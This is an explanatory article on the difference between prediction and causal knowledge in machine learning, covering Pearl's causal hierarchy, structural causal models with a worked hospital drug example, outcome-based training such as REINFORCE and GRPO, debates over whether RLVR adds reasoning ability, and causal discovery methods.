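# Learning from outcome feedback and learning causal explanations in machine learning

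## The difference between predicting an outcome and knowing its cause

In machine learning, programs learn a skill from data or from trial and error instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most machine learning relies on outcome feedback, a training signal based only on the result and not on how the program reached it. For example, a program that sorts X-ray images by diagnosis is scored on whether each diagnosis is correct, and a chess program is scored on whether it wins. Training adjusts the program's internal settings to raise these scores.

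A causal model represents which variables influence which, and how, and it predicts the effect of changing any of them. Good forecasts do not require a causal model. Buijsman's *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* gives the example of drownings and ice cream sales, which rise and fall together because nice weather increases both. A program could forecast drownings well from ice cream sales for years, but banning ice cream would not prevent any drownings. The weather is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together even if neither affects the other.

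A high score therefore doesn't show whether a system has learned what causes what. Asking that question properly requires more exact terms than "correlation is not causation", and many of those now in use come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) formalized in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*.

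Association is the level of seeing. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among cases where X is observed, such as the probability that a patient with a certain symptom has a disease. Intervention is the level of doing. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone sets X to x, whatever value it would otherwise have had, such as the probability that a headache will go away if a person takes an aspirin. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular past case had something been different. For example, someone whose headache went away after taking an aspirin might ask whether it would have gone away without it.

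The sum of two dice carries information about the difference between them but has no effect on it. Suppose an observer learns only the sum and the difference. If the observer sees a sum of 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference is 0. If the observer instead decides to report the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the probability that the difference is 0 is still 1/6.

Bareinboim and colleagues place supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, at the level of association. They place reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards, at the level of intervention, because the program's own actions can serve as interventions.

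### A drug that looks harmful

An invented hospital shows how far apart the levels can lie. Half of its patients are severely ill and half mildly. Doctors give a certain drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Of the severely ill, 50% recover with the drug and 40% without it; of the mildly ill, 90% recover with it and 80% without it. For 1,000 patients the records look like this:

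| | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All patients | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

Treated patients recover less often than untreated ones, 58% against 72%, although the drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in both groups. The bottom row compares a mostly severe group with a mostly mild one. To find the effect of the drug, one has to hold the mix of patients fixed. If everyone received it, half of the patients would recover at the severe rate and half at the mild rate:

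P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%

The association weights the same recovery rates differently. 80% of treated patients have severe cases, so P(recovery | drug) = 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%.

A program trained to forecast recovery from the prescription alone would learn that patients given the drug are less likely to recover. This forecast is correct, and a hospital could use it to plan how many beds it will need next month. But treating it as advice and withdrawing the drug would be dangerous, because recoveries would fall from 65% of all patients to 60%. The forecast would also become inaccurate if the doctors changed their prescribing habits. This makes the prescription a shortcut, meaning a feature that correlates with the right answer in training but does not cause it.

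Records of past outcomes can make a treatment look better or worse than it would be if everyone received it. In an example that Bareinboim and colleagues construct, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But if everyone took the drug, only 25% would survive, and if no one did, 40% would. The doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with a symptom that appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease, and the drug suits those people. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a clinic that gives the better of two treatments only to the oldest fifth of its patients, none of whom recovers on either. The clinic's records therefore show a recovery rate of zero for that treatment, although it would cure 40% of patients if everyone received it.

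### Structural causal models

These calculations rely on a structural causal model, which has four parts. The endogenous variables are the ones the model accounts for. In the hospital example, these are severity S, the drug X and recovery Y. The background variables, or noise, represent everything else that makes a difference, such as a patient's constitution or a doctor's mood. Each endogenous variable has a mechanism, a function that determines its value from some of the other variables and its own noise. The last part is a probability distribution over the noise. This is the only source of chance, so once the noise has a value, the mechanisms determine everything else.

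For the hospital one can write the mechanisms as follows, with U_X and U_Y as independent random numbers between 0 and 1:

- S: a fair coin decides whether the patient is severely or mildly ill.
- X: the patient gets the drug if U_X is below 0.8 (severe) or below 0.2 (mild).
- Y: the patient recovers if U_Y is below the recovery rate for that severity and treatment, for example below 0.5 for a severely ill patient on the drug.

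The causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose mechanism uses it. Here the arrows go from severity to drug, from severity to recovery, and from drug to recovery. The graph shows which variables influence which, but not how strongly or in what form.

All three kinds of question now have a definite answer. For an association, we run the model unchanged and count the outcomes. For an intervention, we replace the mechanism that sets X with a constant and leave the rest of the model alone. Under do(X = 1), severity no longer affects who gets the drug, so the patients taking it are an even mix of severe and mild cases, and 70% of them recover. A randomised trial does the same thing physically by assigning the drug with a coin toss instead of the doctors' judgement.

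A counterfactual also uses what happened to the individual patient. If a severely ill patient took the drug and recovered, her noise term U_Y must be below 0.5. If we keep the same noise and rerun the model without treatment, she recovers only if U_Y is below 0.4. So there is an 80% chance that she would have recovered anyway and a 20% chance that the drug caused her recovery.

### What a perfect trial leaves open

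That 20% depends on the exact form of the mechanism for recovery, and no experiment reveals it. Suppose that the hospital runs an ideal trial on a vast number of patients and establishes the two totals, 70% with the drug and 60% without, beyond doubt. It then asks what share of its patients recover because of the drug, meaning that they would recover with it and would not recover without it. Two populations of 100 patients fit the trial equally well:

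| How the patient responds | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers with or without the drug | 60 | 30 |
| Recovers only with the drug | 10 | 40 |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0 | 30 |
| Recovers in neither case | 30 | 0 |
| Total recovering if all get the drug | 70 | 70 |
| Total recovering if none get it | 60 | 60 |

In population A, the drug helps 10% of people and hurts nobody. In population B, it helps 40% and prevents the recovery of 30%. In any population with the same recovery rates, the share who recover only if they take the drug must be between 10% and 40%. It must be at least 10% because the recovery rate is 10 percentage points higher with the drug, and it cannot exceed 40% because only 40% fail to recover without it.

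The obstacle is that nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) notes that no controlled experiment can be rerun on people who have already been treated to see how they would have fared without the treatment. According to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026), researchers have mostly settled for limits instead of exact figures. The paper lists legal responsibility and the choice of whom to treat first among the uses of such quantities. Tian and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (2000) derives the tightest limits that trial results and ordinary records together allow. In the hospital example, the doctors' records do not narrow the range, which stays at 10% to 40%.

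More detailed trial results narrow the range somewhat. If the trial reports severe and mild cases separately, the upper limit falls to 35%, since 80% of the mildly ill recover without the drug and at most 20% of them can owe their recovery to it. These results cannot narrow the range further, as a small change to the structural model shows. Suppose the mechanism for treated patients stays the same, but untreated patients recover when U_Y is high instead of low (above 0.6 for severe cases and above 0.2 for mild ones). This could describe a drug that works badly in exactly those people who would have recovered without it. Every recovery rate in the records and the trial stays the same, but the share of patients who recover because of the drug rises from 10% to 35%. The severely ill woman who took the drug and recovered now certainly owes her recovery to it, whereas under the earlier mechanism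 the chance was one in five.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the hospital's problem is the normal one. They call the structural causal model that generates the data the true model. A higher level of the causal hierarchy collapses to a lower one if every model that has the same observed variables as the true model, and agrees with it on all lower-level questions, also agrees with it on all higher-level questions. Lower-level data would then be enough to answer every higher-level question. Under their causal hierarchy theorem, collapse almost never happens, meaning that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of having a collapse. The proof covers models with finitely many variables and values and no causal loops.

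Associations alone never fully determine the effects of interventions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) also establishes this in a different mathematical setting. One way to build a rival model that fits the same data but implies different effects is to let a single hidden factor determine every observed variable. In the hospital example, this factor would determine how ill a patient is, whether the doctor prescribes the drug and whether the patient recovers, in proportions that exactly reproduce the table of records. The drug would then have no effect, and 65% of patients would recover whether everyone received it or no one did.

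Experimental results do not determine counterfactuals except in rare cases, such as when the relationship between the variables is deterministic. In other cases, one can change which noise values go with which responses without changing any experimental total, as in the second version of the recovery mechanism.

More records of the same kind, even from a million patients, would make the 58% and 72% recovery rates more precise but leave the effect of the drug as uncertain as before. The records still limit the possible values of P(recovery | do(drug)). Of the 1,000 patients, 290 took the drug and recovered. If the 500 untreated patients had also taken it, anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered, so the records alone place P(recovery | do(drug)) between 29% and 79%.

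The theorem concerns only what data determine by themselves. Data combined with assumptions can still support causal conclusions. The calculation of 70% and 60% above used no trial, only the records and the assumption that severity is the only common cause of prescription and recovery. Given that assumption, the answer is exact. Assumptions can also make counterfactual questions answerable. If we assume that the drug never prevents a recovery, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, we can conclude that exactly 10% of patients recover because of it. Bareinboim (2025) describes causal inference as an engine that takes in a question, some data and a model encoding the assumptions, and returns whether the answer can be computed from them.

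Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, note that causal conclusions require assumptions beyond those that purely associational analysis needs. Records alone cannot rule out that the doctors were also responding to something nobody wrote down. Support for assuming they were not has to come from experiments or from background knowledge, such as how the drug acts in the body. The theorem therefore rules out a machine learning system gaining causal knowledge from passively collected data alone, but leaves open whether it can do so with the help of its own actions or of assumptions that its designers build in.

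### What makes a causal model an explanation

A causal explanation is a statement of why an outcome occurred and how it would change if someone changed its causes. This definition follows the interventionist account of explanation that Woodward (1997) developed. For Woodward, an explanation must show not only that an outcome was to be expected but also how it would have differed under different conditions. He calls these "what if things had been different" questions. Suppose a patient taking a drug dies in hospital. The fact that only 58% of patients on the drug recover makes his death less surprising, but does not explain it, because it suggests that he would have had a better chance without the drug. The relevant changes are idealised interventions, which affect the outcome only through the variable in question. A doctor who prescribes the drug and also moves the patient to a better ward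 has not intervened on the drug alone.

Buijsman applies this standard to machine learning and concludes that a system provides scientific explanations if it provides causal relations, but that accurate predictions do not guarantee such explanations.

In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, the physicist David Deutsch (2015) defines a scientific explanation as a statement of what exists in reality, how it behaves, and how that accounts for the thing to be explained. In his view, theories must imply predictions but do not consist of them. An explanation is bad to the extent that it seems not to account for its subject, conflicts with explanations that are otherwise good, or could easily be adapted to account for anything. He calls explanations that avoid the last fault "hard to vary". Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence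 Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, retells Deutsch's example of the Greek myth that attributes the seasons to the goddess Demeter and her daughter's marriage contract with Hades. The myth would account for the seasons just as well with another god or another contract, so its details do not help explain them.

Deutsch argues that this property gives a theory "reach", the ability to hold in situations unlike those that prompted it. In *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, Elton (2020) argues that deep learning lacks reach. Habaraduwa agrees, and contrasts deep learning with general relativity, which predicted black holes before anyone had observed one. Both authors argue from examples, and experiments are needed to determine how far trained systems extrapolate.

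"Hard to vary" has been difficult to define precisely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes giving each explanation E the score log(Acc(E)) − k(E), where Acc stands for accuracy and k for complexity. Hard-to-vary explanations are those whose score is a local maximum, higher than that of any slightly altered version. Any small edit then either loses more in accuracy than it gains in simplicity, or adds more complexity than the gain in accuracy justifies. This captures why patching a theory with exceptions makes it worse. But a short formula that uses prescriptions to predict recovery might also be at such a maximum without describing what the drug does.

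Woodward's and Deutsch's accounts often agree, but they differ in a few ways that matter for judging a machine. Woodward's covers only causal explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes that interventionists need not deny that other kinds exist, though the version it presents does not try to cover them. Deutsch's definition is not limited to causes. Among the things one might want explained, he includes the fact that gravity and electrostatics both follow an inverse-square law, which no intervention could change. However, Deutsch requires more of an explanation's content. The claim "The drug raises the recovery rate by ten points at either level of severity" meets Woodward's standard in a modest way, because it correctly predicts what happens when doctors give or withhold the drug. For Deutsch, it is closer to a regularity that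 still needs explaining until someone can describe what the drug does in the body.

Woodward and Deutsch also differ in how to find fault with an explanation. Under Woodward's standard, one runs an experiment, changing the cause to see whether the outcome changes as the explanation implies. Deutsch holds that people reject the overwhelming majority of theories without any test, because those theories are bad explanations. The theory that a hidden factor fixes illness, prescription and recovery all at once is a good candidate for such rejection. It fits the hospital's records perfectly, but it would have fitted any other records too, so more records of the same kind could never exclude it. A trial could, because the theory implies that the drug makes no difference to recovery, but few doctors would wait for a trial before dismissing it. They could still be wrong, since Deutsch allows that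 a good explanation may contain less truth than a bad one. Unrecorded common causes are also ordinary in medicine, so a specific proposal, such as that the doctors were also responding to the patients' age, would be a much better explanation than the all-purpose hidden factor and would deserve a test.

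## How training on outcomes works and what it achieves

The simplest outcome feedback is a list of right answers. In supervised learning, a program assigns a probability to each possible answer y for an input x, and a loss function measures how far these probabilities fall short of the recorded answers. A standard choice is the average negative log-likelihood:

L(θ) = −(1/n) × Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

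Here θ stands for the program's adjustable settings, or parameters, and the sum runs over n training examples. The loss is zero if the program gives every recorded answer a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability of any recorded answer approaches zero. Training repeatedly computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

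Suppose a program trained on the hospital records sees only whether a patient took the drug, and gives treated patients a recovery probability of p. Of the 500 treated patients, 290 recovered and 210 did not, so they add −290 log p − 210 log(1 − p) to the total loss. This is smallest when 290/p = 210/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.58. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 0.72. The program therefore learns to predict the recovery rates in the records, and the loss does not depend on why the doctors treated the patients they did.

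Large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, start with the same kind of training. The input is a stretch of existing text, and the recorded answer is the token that comes next in that text. This training produces a base model, which developers then train further.

### Learning from rewards

Often nobody has a right answer to copy, but someone can tell a good result from a bad one. In reinforcement learning, the program has a policy π_θ(y | x), which gives the probability of each action y in situation x. It tries an action, receives a reward r, and adjusts its parameters to raise the expected reward:

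J(θ) = E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from π_θ

The reward comes from outside the program, from a patient or a finished game of chess, so there is usually no formula for it to differentiate. Policy gradient methods differentiate the policy's own probabilities instead. Because ∇π = π × ∇log π, the gradient becomes

∇J(θ) = E[r(x, y) × ∇log π_θ(y | x)]

and the program can estimate the right-hand side from its own trials. The most basic version, REINFORCE, adds a small multiple of r × ∇log π to the parameters after each trial. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, successful actions become more likely. The supervised update has the same form, with the recorded answer in place of the sampled one and a reward of 1 every time.

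Suppose a program assigns the hospital's drug itself. It gives the drug with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), whatever the severity, and earns 1 for each recovery. If p starts at 0.5, ∇log π is +0.5 when the program gives the drug and −0.5 when it does not. Half of the patients get the drug and 70% of them recover; of the other half, 60% recover. The average update is therefore proportional to

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.025

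so the program gradually gives the drug to more patients. But the update for any one recovery is +0.5 or −0.5, twenty times the size of the average, so the program needs many patients to find the right direction. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, such as the average recovery rate, leaves the average update unchanged and makes it less noisy. The difference between the reward and the baseline is the advantage of the action.

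### Comparing answers within a group

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies policy gradients to language models. The model writes its reasoning, often called a chain of thought, followed by a final answer. A checker compares the answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code on tests, and returns 1 or 0.

The older PPO algorithm (proximal policy optimization) estimates the baseline with a second neural network, typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes as the dominant algorithm for RLVR. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and compares their rewards R₁, R₂ and so on with each other:

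Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Every token of answer i receives the same advantage Âᵢ. Training then maximises the average over all tokens of

min(ρ × Âᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Âᵢ)

where ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability too much at once. The original version also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

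Suppose a model gives four answers to the question "Simplify 16/64":

| Reasoning | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides both numbers by 16 | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| Crosses out the 6 in both numbers | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| Halves both numbers three times to get 2/8, then slips | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Subtracts 15 from both numbers | 1/49 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Crossing out the sixes receives the same reward as dividing by 16, even though the same method would wrongly turn 16/65 into 1/5. Training also makes the three correct steps in the third answer less likely, along with the mistake. The credit assignment problem is working out which parts of a long sequence are responsible for its result, and outcome feedback does not solve it within a single answer. One response is process supervision, which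 scores the individual steps.

The advantages also depend on how hard the question is for the model. If only one answer in four is right, it gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO called DAPO, which keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

Over many answers, good reasoning can still come out ahead. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove this under two assumptions. Correct reasoning must lead to a right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does (with probability α against β, where α > β), and the groups must be large and contain both right and wrong answers. If a share c of the model's answers use correct reasoning and σ is the standard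 deviation of the rewards, the average advantages approach

correct reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ

incorrect reasoning: −c(α − β)/σ

For example, if c = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, correct reasoning gets about +1.0 on average and incorrect reasoning about −0.4. The result depends entirely on the gap between α and β. The calculation also groups all incorrect reasoning together, although a particular flawed method can score much higher than the group's average. If crossing out digits gave the right answer for every fraction in the training set, as it does for 16/64 and 19/95, it would score as well as correct division on every question.

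### Passive and active feedback

The program that assigned the drug learned from the true recovery rates, 70% with the drug and 60% without it. This is active feedback, because the program's own choices produced the outcomes. A program that learns from the doctors' records gets passive feedback. The doctors also treated half of their patients, and 29% of all their patients took the drug and recovered, while 36% recovered without it. The same update rule gives an average update of 0.29 × 0.5 − 0.36 × 0.5 = −0.035, so the program would learn to withhold a drug that works.

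Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, set out when the frequencies that a learner observes equal the effects of its actions. The action must come before the outcome, and no unobserved variable may influence both. In particular, if the learner's observations X include every direct cause of the action A, then

P(Y | X, do(A)) = P(Y | X, A)

They argue that an agent learning from its own experience meets this condition because it has access to whatever it based its actions on. The agent must also use that information. A program that gave the drug mostly to severe cases, as the doctors do, would get 58% and 72% again unless it compared patients of equal severity.

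The condition can fail when the data come from someone who saw more than the learner does. Schulte and Poupart describe a program that learns to drive from human demonstrations. The human driver reacts to the tail light of the car in front, but the program receives only the cars' positions and speeds, so the tail light is an unobserved confounder. An injury may also affect both whether a hockey player shoots and whether he scores, which misleads a coach who does not know about the injury. This problem does not arise if the logged data contain everything the original decision-maker saw. Go players see the whole board, so AlphaGo could begin by learning from the games of Go masters without this problem.

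Active feedback, like a perfect trial, does not show whether a particular patient who recovered would have recovered without the drug. Schulte and Poupart find that answering such hindsight questions requires a causal model, even when the agent learns from its own actions.

RLVR gives active feedback, since the model writes the answers that are rewarded. However, the model's actions affect only the checker's verdict. A model trained to answer medical questions learns which answers match the answer key, without ever treating a patient. If the key's author had compared 58% with 72% and wrongly concluded that the drug was harmful, training would reward the model for repeating the mistake.

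### What outcome training has achieved

Outcome training has achieved the most where results are easy to check. In Atari video games and in Go, programs trained by reinforcement learning have found new strategies and surpassed human players. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao et al., 2025) explains that developers of language models also turned to outcome training because writing complete examples of long tasks for a model to imitate is expensive and often infeasible, and because a model that explores can find strategies that no human example contains.

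Mathematics shows how quickly the resulting systems have improved. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems maintained by the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

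A score like this reflects everything that went into a system, including its size and the text it learned from. Comparing one model before and after reinforcement learning better isolates the contribution of rewards. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning raised a small model's accuracy from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, which contains competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems. The training questions all related to these two sets, but accuracy on the Chinese test CMATH also rose, from 84.6% to 88.8%. The rewards came from a second model that had learned to score answers, so this was not strictly RLVR.

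According to *Escaping the Verifier*, RLVR needs a checker, which confines it to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. A research report has no answer key. Sang and colleagues warn that when models do research on the open web, outcome rewards may reinforce spurious correlations instead of claims grounded in fact.

### New ability or better odds

A higher score can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or only that it has become more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. To tell the two apart, researchers let the model try each problem k times and measure pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once.

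Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is over 99%. If reinforcement learning raises the chance to 90% on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but it solves fewer of the problems when given 256 attempts at each.

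In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RLVR models did better than their base models with few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, increased. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model sample correct solutions more efficiently without giving it fundamentally new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger model, did extend the range of problems it could solve.

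*DeepSeekMath* contains an early version of this finding. Reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer across several attempts correct more often, but did not improve its pass@k.

Wen and colleagues object that pass@k counts lucky guesses, because a base model that tries a mathematics problem hundreds of times may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. They therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. On this measure, with another language model judging the reasoning, the RLVR version of a 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than the base model at every k up to 1,024.

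Lucky guesses probably do not explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They checked by hand the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The sample is small, and the problems are much easier than olympiad mathematics problems. But base models also overtook trained ones in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. However, Wen and colleagues cite other researchers' work in which RLVR improved pass@k for k up to 1,024, with a lasting improvement on a recent programming benchmark.

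Part of the disagreement is over what counts as something a base model can already do. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof, so saying that a model can solve a problem is meaningful only for a realistic number of attempts. Someone who has no way to check answers gains little from a model that is right once in 200 attempts, because they cannot tell which attempt to trust. For the models in these experiments, the evidence suggests that training made correct answers more likely rather than adding new abilities. The FrontierMath result does not settle whether this is true of current systems, because that would require comparing a system with its own base model over many attempts.

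### Searching for an answer the model never gives

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove that learning from rewards for final answers can take far more attempts than learning from rewards for steps. Similarly, finding the combination of a lock with 20 ten-digit dials may take 10²⁰ attempts if the only feedback is whether it opens, but 200 are enough if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit.

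In this setting, each prompt has exactly one correct response, a sequence of N tokens, each chosen from k possibilities. Training adjusts only the model's last, linear layer and keeps its input features fixed. Some choice of weights for this layer must score each correct token above every alternative by a margin γ, given that the earlier tokens are correct. An outcome reward is 1 if the whole sequence is correct, while a step reward shows after each token whether the response is correct so far.

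If the base model already produces the correct response with probability α, the number of rewards needed for training grows in proportion to 1/α. That is manageable when α is one in a thousand. But if the base model guesses at random among k options at each of N steps, α is k^−N, and the number of rewards grows exponentially with the length of the response. With step rewards, it grows only in proportion to N × k. The exponential growth is a worst case, but a better algorithm could not avoid it, because the proof constructs problems on which every method that uses only outcome rewards and the base model needs exponentially many rewards.

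Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu ran a simulation with 32 kinds of prompt, four of which the base model had almost no chance of answering correctly. Policy gradient with outcome rewards never improved the model on these four, but step rewards did. They also compared the language model Qwen3-8B with its base version on 500 mathematics problems, and both failed completely on the hardest ones. But they sampled only 64 answers per problem, which is too few to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance of success from zero.

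These results support Yue and colleagues' account, but the assumptions behind them make outcome rewards look weaker than they often are. Most mathematics problems have many acceptable solutions, which gives a model more than one way to succeed. The step rewards are also assumed to be perfectly accurate, but real graders of reasoning make mistakes.

### Learning to reason from easier problems

Outcome rewards can also lead a model to learn a general procedure if the training problems are suitable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that using a curriculum to control the difficulty of training problems can improve a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why difficulty matters for transformers, the type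 of neural network behind most language models.

In one task, the model is given a starting point and the links of two separate chains of n points each, in no particular order. It must name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. The model may write down other points first, and it receives a reward only if the first endpoint it writes is the right one. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve every version of the task in a single step. With intermediate steps, it can follow the chain link by link or move back and forth along it until it happens to reach the end. Both methods can earn nearly the full reward.

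Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training leads to the direct method if a fixed share of the training problems start close to the end of a chain. Training time grows with the square of n, and the trained model can solve problems that start farther from the end than any it was trained on. If every training problem starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n. An untrained model that starts this far away will almost certainly jump to another part of the two chains before it reaches an endpoint. After such a jump, either endpoint is equally likely, so the reward carries almost no information about whether the earlier steps were good. When the model starts near the end, one or two correct steps earn the reward, and the same kind of step then works everywhere on the chain.

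The proof covers a transformer with one simplified layer, in which training changes only the part that determines which tokens the model attends to. Training follows the exact average gradient in infinitely small steps. At the start, the model treats all points alike, is already more likely to move forward than backward, and has some chance of switching chains. It can output only points, and never the same one twice in a row. The positive result also requires that no training problems be of intermediate difficulty, a condition the researchers believe is a quirk of their proof. When they relaxed most of these conditions in simulations, the main results still held.

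They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, to solve systems of arithmetic equations, rewarding only the final answer and its format. After training on only the hardest of 15 levels, it solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. Training on a mixture of all 15 levels raised this to 96.2%, and training on only the ten easiest levels raised it to 91.6%. Training on very simple problems alone failed. In a version of the task where each variable depended on just one other, a language model judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the dependencies back from the question and then calculated forward, although the reward never depended on the order of the steps.

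## How a system can be built to learn causes

Causal discovery is the task of working out a causal graph from data. The hospital calculations started from a known graph, whereas a causal discovery program starts with only the records and has to find the arrows. The causal hierarchy theorem rules out doing this from records alone, so every method adds assumptions, a different kind of data, or both.

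### Why an arrow's direction often stays open

Suppose the program has data only on severity and the drug. The hospital's records could come from doctors giving the drug mostly to severe cases, as in the original model. They could also arise if a coin toss decided who got the drug and the drug raised the rate of severe illness from 20% to 80%. More records would not show which model is right, because both imply the same proportions. The models' predictions differ only for interventions. If everyone took the drug, half of the patients would be severely ill under the first model and 80% under the second. The same problem affects any two variables, since P(x) × P(y | x) always equals P(y) × P(x | y).

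A third variable sometimes settles the matter. Here are the possible graphs in which A and C each have a connection to B but not to each other:

| Graph | Are A and C related? | Are they related among cases with the same B? |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | Yes | No |
| A ← B ← C | Yes | No |
| A ← B → C | Yes | No |
| A → B ← C | No | Yes |

The top three graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same independences between variables, so testing for independence cannot distinguish them. In the bottom graph, B is a collider, a common effect of A and C. For example, A and C could be the rolls of two dice and B their sum. Knowing one roll doesn't help predict the other, but anyone who also knows the sum can work it out.

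The PC algorithm, a classic discovery method, starts by connecting every pair of variables. It removes the connection between any two that are independent, either overall or among cases that agree on some of the other variables. It then looks for colliders and works out which other directions follow from them. In the hospital's records, any two of severity, drug and recovery are related, whether or not the third is held fixed. PC therefore removes no connections and finds no colliders, so all six ways of drawing the arrows without a loop remain possible.

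One more column would be enough to determine the direction of every arrow. Suppose the records also show whether each doctor attended a course on the drug. Doctors who attended give it to 90% of their severe cases and 30% of their mild ones, while the others give it to 70% and 10%. Half of each group's patients are severely ill, so attendance and severity are independent. But among treated patients, 75% of those whose doctor attended are severely ill, compared with 87.5% of the rest. The drug is therefore a collider, with arrows coming in from both attendance and severity. Among patients with the same severity and treatment, attendance has no relation to recovery. Recovery therefore cannot also have an arrow into the drug, so the arrow between them must run from the drug to recovery. An arrow from recovery to severity would then create a loop, so severity must influence recovery.

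This reasoning assumes that the graph has no loops and that no unrecorded variable influences two of the recorded ones. It also assumes faithfulness, which means that independences in the data come from missing arrows and not from effects that happen to cancel. If the doctors gave the drug to 62.5% of severe cases and 37.5% of mild ones, the recovery rate would be 65% both among patients who took it and among those who didn't, because the drug's benefit would exactly offset the greater share of severe cases among those who took it. PC would then wrongly delete the arrow from the drug to recovery.

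### Scoring graphs and running experiments

Other methods give every candidate graph a score for how well it fits. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion,

score = log L − (k/2) × log n

where L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the graph, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of cases. With 1,000 patients, an extra parameter must raise log L by about 3.5 to be worth including. Markov equivalent graphs normally get equal scores, so the direction problem remains, along with the assumption about unrecorded variables.

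The search is also enormous, since three variables allow 25 graphs without loops and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. An algorithm called NOTEARS therefore replaces the search with gradient-based training. It collects the strengths of all possible arrows between d variables in a matrix B and requires, in the form given by Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*,

tr(exp(B ⊙ B)) − d = 0

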